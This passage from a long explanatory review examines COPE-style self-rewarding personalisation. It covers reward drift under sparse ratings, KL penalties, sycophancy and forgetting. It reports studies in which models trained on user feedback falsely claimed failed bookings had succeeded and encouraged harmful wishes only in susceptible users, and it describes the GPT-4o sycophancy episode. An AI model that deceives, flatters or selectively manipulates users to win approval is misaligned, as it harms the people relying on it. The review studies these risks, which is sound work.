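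COPE showed no collapse, but it trained for only 51 updates, whereas the earliest decline on DAPO came after 400 steps at the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The tasks and algorithms differ, so the step counts aren't directly comparable. COPE also had real ratings for at least a quarter of its interactions, which these failed runs lacked. Its stability is encouraging for that amount of feedback and length of training, but it doesn't rule out a later collapse with fewer ratings.

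### How a few true answers can help

An extension of the GSM8K experiment gives the most hopeful result for sparse feedback. For a randomly chosen share of problems, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the text that the grader read. Accuracy remained stable throughout the long training run when they did this for 10% of problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

This figure is close to real feedback rates, but 1% may not be enough for COPE, partly because of the form of its reward. When the reward is the log of the grader's probability that a solution is correct, a few exposed mistakes can have a large effect. If a grader with the true answer gives a wrong solution a 0.1% probability of being correct, the reward is ln 0.001, or −6.9, whereas a misled grader that gives the same solution 99% produces a reward of about −0.01. COPE's grades run only from 0 to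 3, so a bad rating can't outweigh hundreds of inflated self-grades in the same way.

Errors about a user's preferences are also more specific than errors in grading maths. A phrase that misleads the grader works on almost any maths problem, so exposing it on one problem discourages the policy from using it on the others. But the model learns little about Ana's taste in hotels from her complaint about a flight. Rating a small share of responses could plausibly limit tricks that work on everyone, such as padding or flattery, but would do less to correct errors about individual preferences.

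However, COPE uses its ratings more fully, because it also trains the grader to predict real ratings, whereas Rentschler and Roberts only showed the grader the true answers. Sun and colleagues tested the value of training the grader. In their system, one language model took turns writing questions, answering them and grading the answers. The question writer received the highest reward for a question when half of several answers to it were graded right and half wrong, since such a question is neither too easy nor too hard.

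When Sun and colleagues left out the grader's training, the system worked well at first. But by the third cycle, the question writer was producing questions that were extremely hard or had no answer. The grader judged these almost at random, so its grades were divided, which earned the question writer a high reward. The part of the system that answered questions had nothing useful to learn from and stopped improving.

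Training the grader on each cycle's new questions and answers greatly reduced the problem, although progress still slowed after several cycles. In the third cycle, adding real data equal to 1% of an existing training set raised accuracy further. COPE's users write their own requests, so its policy can't exploit the grader through questions it writes itself. But the failure began when questions differed from those the grader could judge, which could also happen in COPE when a user's interests move into unfamiliar subjects.

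### What the theory guarantees

The theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* might seem to contradict these failures, because it proves that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. Its conclusion concerns the model's confidence in its own most likely answer, *y*\*. After *T* rounds with *n* samples each, Fu and colleagues bound the share of prompts on which the model gives *y*\* a probability of 1 − *δ* or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

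(1/(*γδ*√*n*)) × [1/√*m* + √*κ*₀/(1 + √(*nm*))^((*T*−1)/2)]

Here *κ*₀ measures how unsure the original model was. It is the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave its most likely answer. Further rounds of training shrink only the term containing *κ*₀, so the 1/√*m* term remains no matter how many rounds are run.

The proof assumes that training can reach the best possible model for its objective. It also assumes that the probability of the most likely answer never falls below *m* on any prompt in any round, and that the log-probability of this answer always exceeds that of the second most likely answer by at least *γ*. If the model's confidence collapsed on some prompts during training, *m* would become tiny and the guarantee would become very weak.

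Long responses have the same effect. If each word in the most likely version of a 200-word itinerary has a probability of 0.9, the whole version has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 1/√*m* is at least 38,000. With 256 samples per round, as in COPE, the bound is far above 1, so it rules out nothing. The bound is more informative for short answers, where a confident model can give one answer most of the probability.

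If the reward is the theorem's log-probability and the KL penalty from the previous round's model has weight 1, the best new policy squares that model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. This can make the model confident in the wrong thing even when every assumption holds. Suppose the model offers Ana a flight with probability 0.60 and a train with probability 0.40. The probability of a flight rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three.

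This is a success by the theorem's standard, even though Ana prefers trains. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds align the model with its own confident outputs rather than with an outside preference. Their result explains how self-rewarding can make a model more decisive, which helps if the answer it initially favours is usually right.

### When users choose what to rate

Unlike COPE's simulated users, real people decide when to rate, and their reasons affect what the grader learns.

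Suppose 10% of the responses Ana receives deserve grade 0, 40% grade 1, 40% grade 2 and 10% grade 3, for an average of 1.5. She rates 30% of the responses she would grade 0 and 2% of the rest. Ben receives the same mix but is more inclined to praise, so he rates 30% of the responses he would grade 3 and 2% of the rest. Both rate just under 5% of their responses.

| User | Average grade when rated | Average grade when unrated |
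|---|---|---|
| Ana, who mostly complains | 0.63 | 1.54 |
| Ben, who mostly praises | 2.38 | 1.46 |

A grader that treated Ben's unrated responses as similar to his rated ones would overrate them by 0.92 on average, and it would underrate Ana's by almost the same amount. A check of the average across both users would not reveal these errors because they nearly cancel out. More ratings of the same kind would reduce the grader's uncertainty about each user's average without correcting the error.

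If whether Ana rates an answer depends only on its subject, her ratings can still represent her views on the subjects she rates. For example, if she rates recipes but never itineraries, the grader can learn her views on recipes but has no direct evidence about travel. If her choice to rate depends on how satisfied she is, her ratings are misleading even within a subject, and so is a simple statistical correction fitted to them.

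Selective rating can also let drift go unnoticed. Many people would complain about a terrible itinerary but say nothing about a mediocre one. Ana might rate a quarter of all the responses she gets but only 2% of those that mildly disappoint her. In the simple model above, those mediocre responses would then be overrated by 1.96 grades in the long run, compared with 0.12 if she rated a quarter of them too. Her complaints would steer the policy away from the worst itineraries, but the inflated self-grades would still reward the mediocre ones.

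### When the user changes

Cao and colleagues tested whether COPE can adapt to new preferences. They first trained it for 51 sessions with 128 users, then replaced each user with a different one and continued training. Each new user inherited the embedding of the user they replaced. The average personalisation score dipped slightly after the switch, then recovered quickly and kept improving, while completeness hardly changed.

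A harder test changed the subject areas as well as the users. COPE trained for 24 sessions with 64 users whose requests came from eight areas, then switched to 64 other users with requests from eight different areas. This time both personalisation and completeness fell immediately, but they rose again as training continued.

Replacing one person with another is a bigger change than most people go through in two months, so the recovery is a good sign. But the dip in the easier test may have been small because much of what the model had learned suited the simulated users in general, as some of the ablations also suggest. The new users began with embeddings trained for other users, so their scores should have dropped a long way if most of COPE's improvement had come from knowledge of individuals.

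The switch also happened to everyone at once, so the shared weights were updated on many ratings that reflected the new preferences. Real people usually change their minds one at a time. If only Ana stopped minding flights, ratings from the other 255 users would not correct the model's estimate of her preferences.

Her own ratings might take a long time to correct the self-grades. At her rate of 51 requests in two months, spread evenly over COPE's 17 areas, she would make one travel request about every three weeks. The average wait for a travel rating would be about eleven weeks at *p* = 0.25 and more than five years at *p* = 0.01. Until then, the self-grades would keep rewarding the assistant for serving her old preferences. Cao and colleagues report users' scores after each shift but not the accuracy of the self-grades, so it is unclear how quickly the grader caught up.

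### What a KL penalty can limit

A given move away from the reference model incurs the same KL penalty whether it helps or harms the user. Suppose the reference model proposes flights and trains to Ana equally often, and the grader scores flights 0.2 higher than trains. Switching entirely to flights would raise the average self-grade by 0.1. The KL divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69. With COPE's weight of 0.01, the penalty would be about 0.007, so the gain would be more than fourteen times the penalty.

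A penalty weight of about 0.5 would hold flights to 60% of the itineraries at the optimum. It would also hold trains to 60% if the grader had correctly scored them 0.2 higher. A penalty strong enough to contain small grading errors also prevents the policy from learning small preferences, which make up much of personalisation.

The penalty is better at discouraging responses that the original model would almost never write. With COPE's weight, the penalty outweighs even a jump from grade 0 to grade 3 if the policy makes a response more than e³⁰⁰ times as probable as the reference does. A page of fixed nonsense would probably exceed that limit. Shafayat and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 with a maximum reward of 1, which gave a looser limit of e¹⁰⁰⁰, and the penalty didn't prevent the collapse into incoherent text.

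A developer can still use KL divergence as a warning sign, since measuring it requires no ratings. On DAPO, it rose sharply when accuracy began to fall. But it would barely change if the model switched from trains to flights in otherwise normal itineraries.

The choice of reference also affects how far errors can accumulate. If a developer used the weight of about 0.5 but replaced the reference with the latest model after each round, the odds of a flight could grow by half each time, raising its probability to 88% after five rounds. COPE avoids this by keeping the original model as its reference throughout.

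## Does the model learn to help the user or to please them?

Even without reward drift, if the model always predicted exactly the rating Ana would have given, training on those predictions could still teach the assistant to mislead her. A rating shows whether Ana approved of a response, and people sometimes approve of responses that are bad for them, often because the responses agree with what they already think. The assistant could therefore learn sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising users when they need correction or disagreement.

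### Approval and benefit

Ana catches a cold a week before her trip to Vienna. She asks the assistant how to recover in time, and mentions that she will take leftover antibiotics because she thinks they'll clear it up faster. They won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't act on viruses. The table gives invented averages for how she would grade four kinds of response on COPE's scale from 0 to 3.

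| | Endorses the antibiotics | Corrects the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraph | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Bulleted list | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Writing in paragraphs raises a response's grade from Ana by 0.7, and agreeing with her raises it by 0.5. The assistant should follow her preference for paragraphs, because she knows best how she likes to read, but it should not follow her preference for agreement. A perfectly calibrated grader would reproduce all four numbers, and a policy trained on them would learn both to write paragraphs and to endorse the antibiotics. The response that would do Ana the most good, a plain paragraph that corrects her, ranks second.

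More ratings wouldn't fix this, because they would only confirm the numbers in the table. Ana also might not change her mind later. She rates the response when she reads it, and if her cold clears up by itself a few days later, she may credit the antibiotics.

COPE's completeness check tests whether a response covers the request, not whether it is true, so an endorsement of the antibiotics could pass. The check might even make matters worse, because if Ana had asked how many tablets to take each day, a response telling her to take none might count as incomplete and receive no reward.

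Agreement is often the right response, which makes sycophancy hard to measure. If Ana had said that antibiotics don't help with colds, the assistant should have agreed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim it should correct. The researchers, most of them at Meta, built a test set called SycoDrift from 3,298 messages. Each message tempts the model to agree with a particular invented user, and comes with a note on whether the user's claim is valid. An LLM judge uses the notes to decide whether any agreement was appropriate. Its verdict matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, and the agreed labels of five experts on 93% of another 99.

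### How much do people reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this judge to examine three public datasets of human choices between responses. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries.

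| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Annotators' preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified because the user is sometimes right. When the user had made a valid factual claim, annotators preferred more agreement by about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and by 4 in Community Alignment. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, they preferred more agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less agreement by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

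These results count against the simple theory that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer it. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for deserved agreement could also learn to associate any agreement with reward. They analysed the choices without training a model on them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The Chatbot Arena figure is the most worrying for personal assistants, because the site's visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. In personalised self-evaluation, too, the person who wrote the request always supplies the rating. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards than having someone else judge the answers. A person who holds a mistaken belief is likely both to put it in the prompt and to prefer an answer that repeats it.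 The 23.4-point margin fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the responses.

### How optimisation magnifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. They start from the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, which weights each of the reference model's responses by e^(*r*/*β*), where *β* is again the weight of the KL penalty. (Their paper uses *β* for the inverse of this weight.)

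Let *q* be the share of the reference model's responses that endorse the user's false belief. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(*r*/*β*) over those responses, and *m*₀ the average over the responses that correct it. After training, the share that endorse the belief is *qm*₁/(*qm*₁ + (1 − *q*)*m*₀), so it has changed by

*q*(1 − *q*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*qm*₁ + (1 − *q*)*m*₀)

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects the belief, so a model with firm knowledge becomes only slightly more sycophantic unless the reward for agreeing is very much larger.

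In Ana's case, suppose the reference model writes only paragraphs and endorses the antibiotics in 20% of them. Endorsements get a reward of 2.8 and corrections get 2.3. The optimal policy then endorses the antibiotics 29% of the time with *β* = 1 and 97% of the time with *β* = 0.1.

Training can also increase the share of endorsements even when corrections earn more on average. Suppose that Ana would give every correction a 2 and most endorsements a 1, but one endorsement in twenty is so charming that she would give it a 3. Corrections now earn 0.9 more on average. With *β* = 1, training lowers the share of endorsements from 20% to 11%. With *β* = 0.1, it raises the share above 99%, because the policy concentrates on the few charming ones.

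Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to human choices between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. They average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, it favours agreement on average whenever this number is positive. The number can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99), or about −0.09, and the reward favours correction.

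COPE skips this step because it fits its grader to individual scores rather than comparisons. If those scores are higher for responses that agree with the user, an accurate grader will also score such responses higher.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Optimising harder for the reward, by choosing from more responses, increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it where the reward favoured correction.

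Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a similar effect during training, with an LLM judge supplying the reward. From a catalogue of 3,602 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they used one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

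They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, against each of the 40 rubrics. For each value, the table shows how much more often the copies trained to emphasise it agreed inappropriately than the copies trained to suppress it.

| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

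By the end, the rates were higher with the emphasising rubrics than with the suppressing ones for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The rates averaged 39.88% with the emphasising rubrics, 36.93% with the suppressing ones and 37.89% with a neutral judge, so about two thirds of the average gap came from emphasising the values and the rest from suppressing them.

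After step 10, the gap grew by roughly a quarter of a point every hundred steps, with no sign of levelling off. Growth that slow would be hard to detect over COPE's 51 updates, though the two set-ups are too different to compare directly.

The effect is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values to make it visible. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. They also tested only one small model and one training algorithm. The experiment shows that training on a well-meant rubric can make a model sycophantic, but not how often this happens with ordinary rubrics.

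### When the reward comes from users

Researchers had warned about training on users' ratings before these measurements were made. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to react badly when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Ana might give that answer a thumbs-up and find out only at the station that she has no ticket.

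In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded it when it did. The model had already been through safety training and at first gave almost entirely appropriate answers, but it learned to encourage these wishes within a few rounds.

Real users would not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the other 98% appropriately. It could distinguish the two groups by their background descriptions, which presented the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted even when the descriptions did not mention these traits explicitly.

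Targeting of this kind is easy to miss in an average. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests. Among COPE's 256 users, 2% would be about five people. Williams and colleagues expected the problem to be worse for models with separate weights for each user. A user embedding could have a similar effect, because it identifies the user whose approval the policy is trained to win.

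These results are a reason to worry about incentives, but they don't show how real users behave. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers and chose the 2% share rather than measuring it in a real population. Every conversation used in training also had a rating, and the model did not grade itself.

A few months later, a milder version of the problem reached the public when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

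OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that this reward weakened the influence of the other reward models.

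OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. According to the same article, its offline tests missed the problem, and some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off" but hadn't been explicitly asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the new version with some users, whose favourable reactions persuaded it to go ahead. That trial had the same flaw as the reward, since both measured whether users liked the responses. Similarly, a developer who checked self-grades against real ratings wouldn't learn whether the ratings favoured flattery.

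OpenAI was less sure about the role of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use details from a person's earlier conversations. *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, a news account of the second post, reports that the company thought memory might worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no definitive evidence. The update combined several changes, and none of these accounts measures how much each contributed. OpenAI's planned remedies included giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, but also adding more personalisation features to give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour.

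### What profiles and memories add

Later experiments support the suspicion about memory, at least for some models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 requests each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The forum's readers had judged the writer to be at fault in every case. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the writer had done anything wrong.

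The models answered each question without any context, with a student's past conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
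| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a brief profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarised. One possible reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, which may have led the models to side with the user. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which suggests that the problem isn't inevitable, but with ten scenarios and 38 students, the study could have missed an effect.

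Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on SycoDrift with invented profiles and conversations. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the average rate was 34% for users who seemed closed to disagreement, 17% for those who seemed moderately open and 14% for those who seemed very open. If the three groups were equally large, the overall rate without a profile was about 22%, and adding one raised it by roughly a third.

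A profile of the wrong user had little effect. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, while long conversations that revealed a user's personality raised it by 1.70 to 2.55. The correct profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

The two studies differ on why context increases sycophancy. In SycoDrift, the profile had to match the user for sycophancy to increase. Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated, computer-generated conversations made some models more sycophantic, by up to 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. They also found no significant link between a model's agreement in the advice scenarios and how well it understood the student's personality.

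In political explanations, two models moved towards a student's views only when they had inferred those views accurately. By the students' own ratings, the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Neither study estimates how often this happens in ordinary use. SycoDrift's messages come from synthetic users and are designed to elicit sycophancy, and Jain and colleagues chose conflicts in which the writer was at fault. Both studies also used text rather than user embeddings. COPE places its embedding directly before every request, where the profile had its largest effect in SycoDrift, but a model may respond differently to learned vectors than to a written profile.

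Personal information can distort a response in ways other than flattery. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with profiles and retrieved conversations. The models brought up irrelevant personal details and left out options that the user would have found useful. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, included 87% of the useful options without personal information and 47% with a profile. The omitted options varied with attributes such as the user's gender and age. If Ana's assistant has a record that she likes trains, it might never mention a direct night bus that she would gladly have taken.

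The same study found that a profile made the models much less resistant to sycophancy. When the researchers reversed a preference stated in the profile, 94.8% of the responses reversed direction. However, part of their scoring measures how much closer a response is to the user's preferences than a general response is, so it may count some welcome personalisation as sycophancy. Wang and colleagues accept that such changes are not always harmful. Their annotators' ratings of usefulness also didn't change in line with the measured changes in behaviour.

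*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test because some of its questions contain a factual error related to the user's interests. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to the error, Qwen3-8B, one of the models that COPE improved, scored 91.6 without memory and between 40.8 and 56.9 with four different memory systems. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers irrelevant and repetitive personalisation, memory lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%.

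The memory systems often retrieved personal details that had nothing to do with the question. After adjusting for length, Hu and colleagues found that the models gave these details more than twice as much attention as the question itself. COPE can't retrieve an embedding by mistake because it has no retrieval step, but it also can't leave the embedding out when a request doesn't need it.

### Rewarding taste without rewarding error

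A developer could add a truth check to COPE's reward, multiplying the reward by 1 if the response passes and by 0 if it fails. Endorsing the antibiotics would then get a reward of 0, while a correction would get 2.3 in a paragraph and 1.6 in a list, so the policy could still learn Ana's taste in formatting.

The check would need to look for more than false statements. A response that recommended rest and fluids without mentioning the antibiotics would contain no errors, but Ana would still take the antibiotics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count omission as one way a model can agree inappropriately. They also label some claims as contested, or as matters of religion or values, because no check could simply mark those true or false.

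The policy may also learn to get around the check. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. Adding general safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. A fact-checker should at least not see Ana's profile or embedding, because either could bias it in the same way as the assistant.

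Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller correction that subtracts a penalty whenever a response endorses a false belief. For a given prompt, the penalty is

*λ* = max{0, *β* ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)}

In the example where endorsements earn 2.8 and corrections 2.3, the penalty on endorsements is 0.5. Both kinds of response then earn 2.3, and the share of endorsements stays at 20% instead of rising. The researchers prove that, among all policies that do not increase sycophancy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model would have learned from the original reward.

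The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that the model started with, so Ana would still get bad advice one time in five. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction in training, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the highest-scoring responses less sycophantic.

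Another option is to withhold personal information from the assistant when it answers factual questions, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. This is straightforward if Ana asks whether antibiotics cure colds, but harder if she asks for a recovery plan that fits around her trip, because a good answer needs both medical facts and her preferences. The assistant could draft the medical advice without her embedding and then use the embedding only to adjust the style, but that adjustment might soften the correction.

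Asking the model to decide what is relevant has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues had models consider whether the personal information was necessary before they answered. This removed most of the irrelevant details but was less effective against sycophancy. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories. The strongest raised scores on their benchmark by up to 20%, but often lowered performance on a test of useful memory, by as much as 8.5%.

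Withholding the embedding from a model trained like COPE would also leave part of the problem unsolved. If rewards for agreement have shaped the shared weights, the assistant may agree with Ana's claim about antibiotics even when it has no information about her.

Developers can also audit the grader by giving it pairs of responses that match in style, where one endorses a false belief and the other corrects it, and counting how often it scores the endorsement higher. This needs no new ratings. They should repeat the test with each user's embedding, since an average over all users could hide a problem that affects only a few. This audit is better than reading a written rubric, which would catch an instruction to avoid correcting users. The mixed results for randomly chosen values suggest that a rubric's wording doesn't reliably predict its effects, and real users don't supply rubrics.

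None of these studies measured sycophancy in a model trained repeatedly on its own predictions of individual users' ratings. COPE's main results don't show whether such training makes a model sycophantic, because a response containing a false claim that the user likes could score well. Sparse feedback could either reduce or increase sycophancy. If a user rated often, the grader could learn that they dislike being corrected. If they rarely rated, the grader would rely more on what other users reward, and might wrongly assume that they prefer agreement to the truth.

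Researchers could test whether self-grades add to the sycophancy a model already learns from user ratings. They would give some of COPE's simulated users false beliefs and have a portion of them mark down any response that corrects them. One model would train on real ratings and self-grades, and another on real ratings alone. After each session, the researchers would measure each model's inappropriate agreement separately for users who punish correction and those who don't.

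## Does continual personalisation erode general abilities?

Training an assistant on Ana's taste in itineraries could also make it worse at arithmetic or less likely to refuse a dangerous request, even if no feedback concerned either. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities through training on new data catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a model uses many of the same weights for itineraries, arithmetic and refusals. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains that changing the weights to fit new data can overwrite those that earlier tasks rely on.

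### How small updates add up

Each training step moves the weights a short distance, *η*, in the direction that reduces the loss (the error) on the new data. If *g*new and *g*old are the gradients of the new and old losses, the step changes the old loss by about

−*η* (*g*old · *g*new)

Learning the new task improves performance on the old one when the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, and worsens it when they point in opposite directions.

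A model that has already learned the old task well has a *g*old close to zero, so this term nearly vanishes. The remaining damage is proportional to *η*², so a single small step does very little, but repeated steps can do much more. Taking 51 equal steps in unrelated directions does about 51 times as much damage as one step, while taking them all in the same direction does 51², or 2,601, times as much. A grader that consistently overrates one kind of response could push the weights the same way in every session.

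### Whose answers can change

The risk to each user depends on which parameters the developer trains.

| Parameters trained | Who can be affected | How to undo the change |
|---|---|---|
| A user embedding, with the model frozen | That user | Remove the embedding |
| A user's adapter, with the base model frozen | That user | Remove the adapter |
| Weights that all users share | Everyone | Restore earlier weights |

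Freezing the model protects its original abilities, but an embedding can still distort answers while it is in use. Written profiles and memories can similarly make a frozen model less accurate.

COPE trains shared weights, so one user's feedback can alter another's answers. Suppose Ana gives high ratings to plain paragraphs. Ideally, training on her ratings makes the model write paragraphs only when it is given her embedding. But it may also make the model write more paragraphs for everyone, including Ben, who prefers lists and hasn't rated anything for a month. Ben's embedding could also become less useful during that month, because COPE fitted it to an older version of the weights.

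Cao and colleagues suggest that a service with millions of users could update the model for one group at a time and support the others by retrieving their past interactions. Retrieval would give Ben's assistant some current information about him, but if everyone used the same model, its answers would still come from weights trained on other people's feedback.

The experiments in which COPE switched to new users could have measured this interference, but after each switch the researchers tested the model only on the new users. The results therefore don't show how well it still served the original group. Testing that would require saved copies of the original embeddings, because training continued to change them after the switch.

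### What COPE's general tests can detect

Cao and colleagues checked three general abilities after the 51 updates. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GSM8K is the set of grade-school maths problems described earlier, and IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's error figures, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent.

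| Test | Original model | After COPE | Change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.12 | 59.93 | −0.19 | −1.3 to +0.9 |
| GSM8K (flexible scoring) | 68.69 | 69.37 | +0.68 | −2.9 to +4.2 |
| IFEval (whole prompt, strict scoring) | 61.74 | 62.66 | +0.92 | −4.9 to +6.7 |

All the changes are smaller than the reported error of a single score, which is 0.40 points for MMLU, about 1.3 for GSM8K and 2.1 for IFEval. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse and supports the paper's conclusion that COPE doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting over this length of training. But the tests could have missed a real loss of about 1 point on MMLU, 3 on GSM8K or 5 on IFEval.

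Comparing the existing results question by question would give a more precise answer, because both versions of the model answered the same questions. If one in ten of GSM8K's 1,319 answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points instead of 3.5. Cao and colleagues report only aggregate scores. On MMLU, the scores for all four subject groups fell, by 0.04 to 0.29 points. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would fall one time in sixteen, so this is at most a hint of a real decline.

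A small loss would matter more in a product that never stops training. If the model lost 1.3 points on MMLU every 51 updates, it would lose about 25 points over 1,000 updates. At one update per request, Ana would reach 1,000 updates in a little over three years. The actual loss may be zero, or forgetting may level off, but a test after 51 updates can't distinguish these possibilities.

The three benchmarks also don't test whether the model refuses harmful requests, corrects a user's false belief, or stays accurate through a long answer or conversation. Cao and colleagues don't mention adding user embeddings to the benchmark prompts, although COPE always includes one in a user's prompt. They report these scores only for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so it's unclear whether the larger models kept their abilities too.

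### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

COPE uses reinforcement learning to update its shared weights, and recent experiments suggest this was a good choice. The usual alternative, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to reproduce example answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured its average loss of accuracy on five other tests.

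For SFT, the example answers came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. For reinforcement learning, the model being trained wrote its own answers and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each incorrect one. The table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on task | RL: loss elsewhere |
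|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT sometimes taught the new task better, especially instruction following, but it always damaged the model's other abilities more. Lowering its learning rate reduced the damage but also left the model worse at the new task, even after more training.

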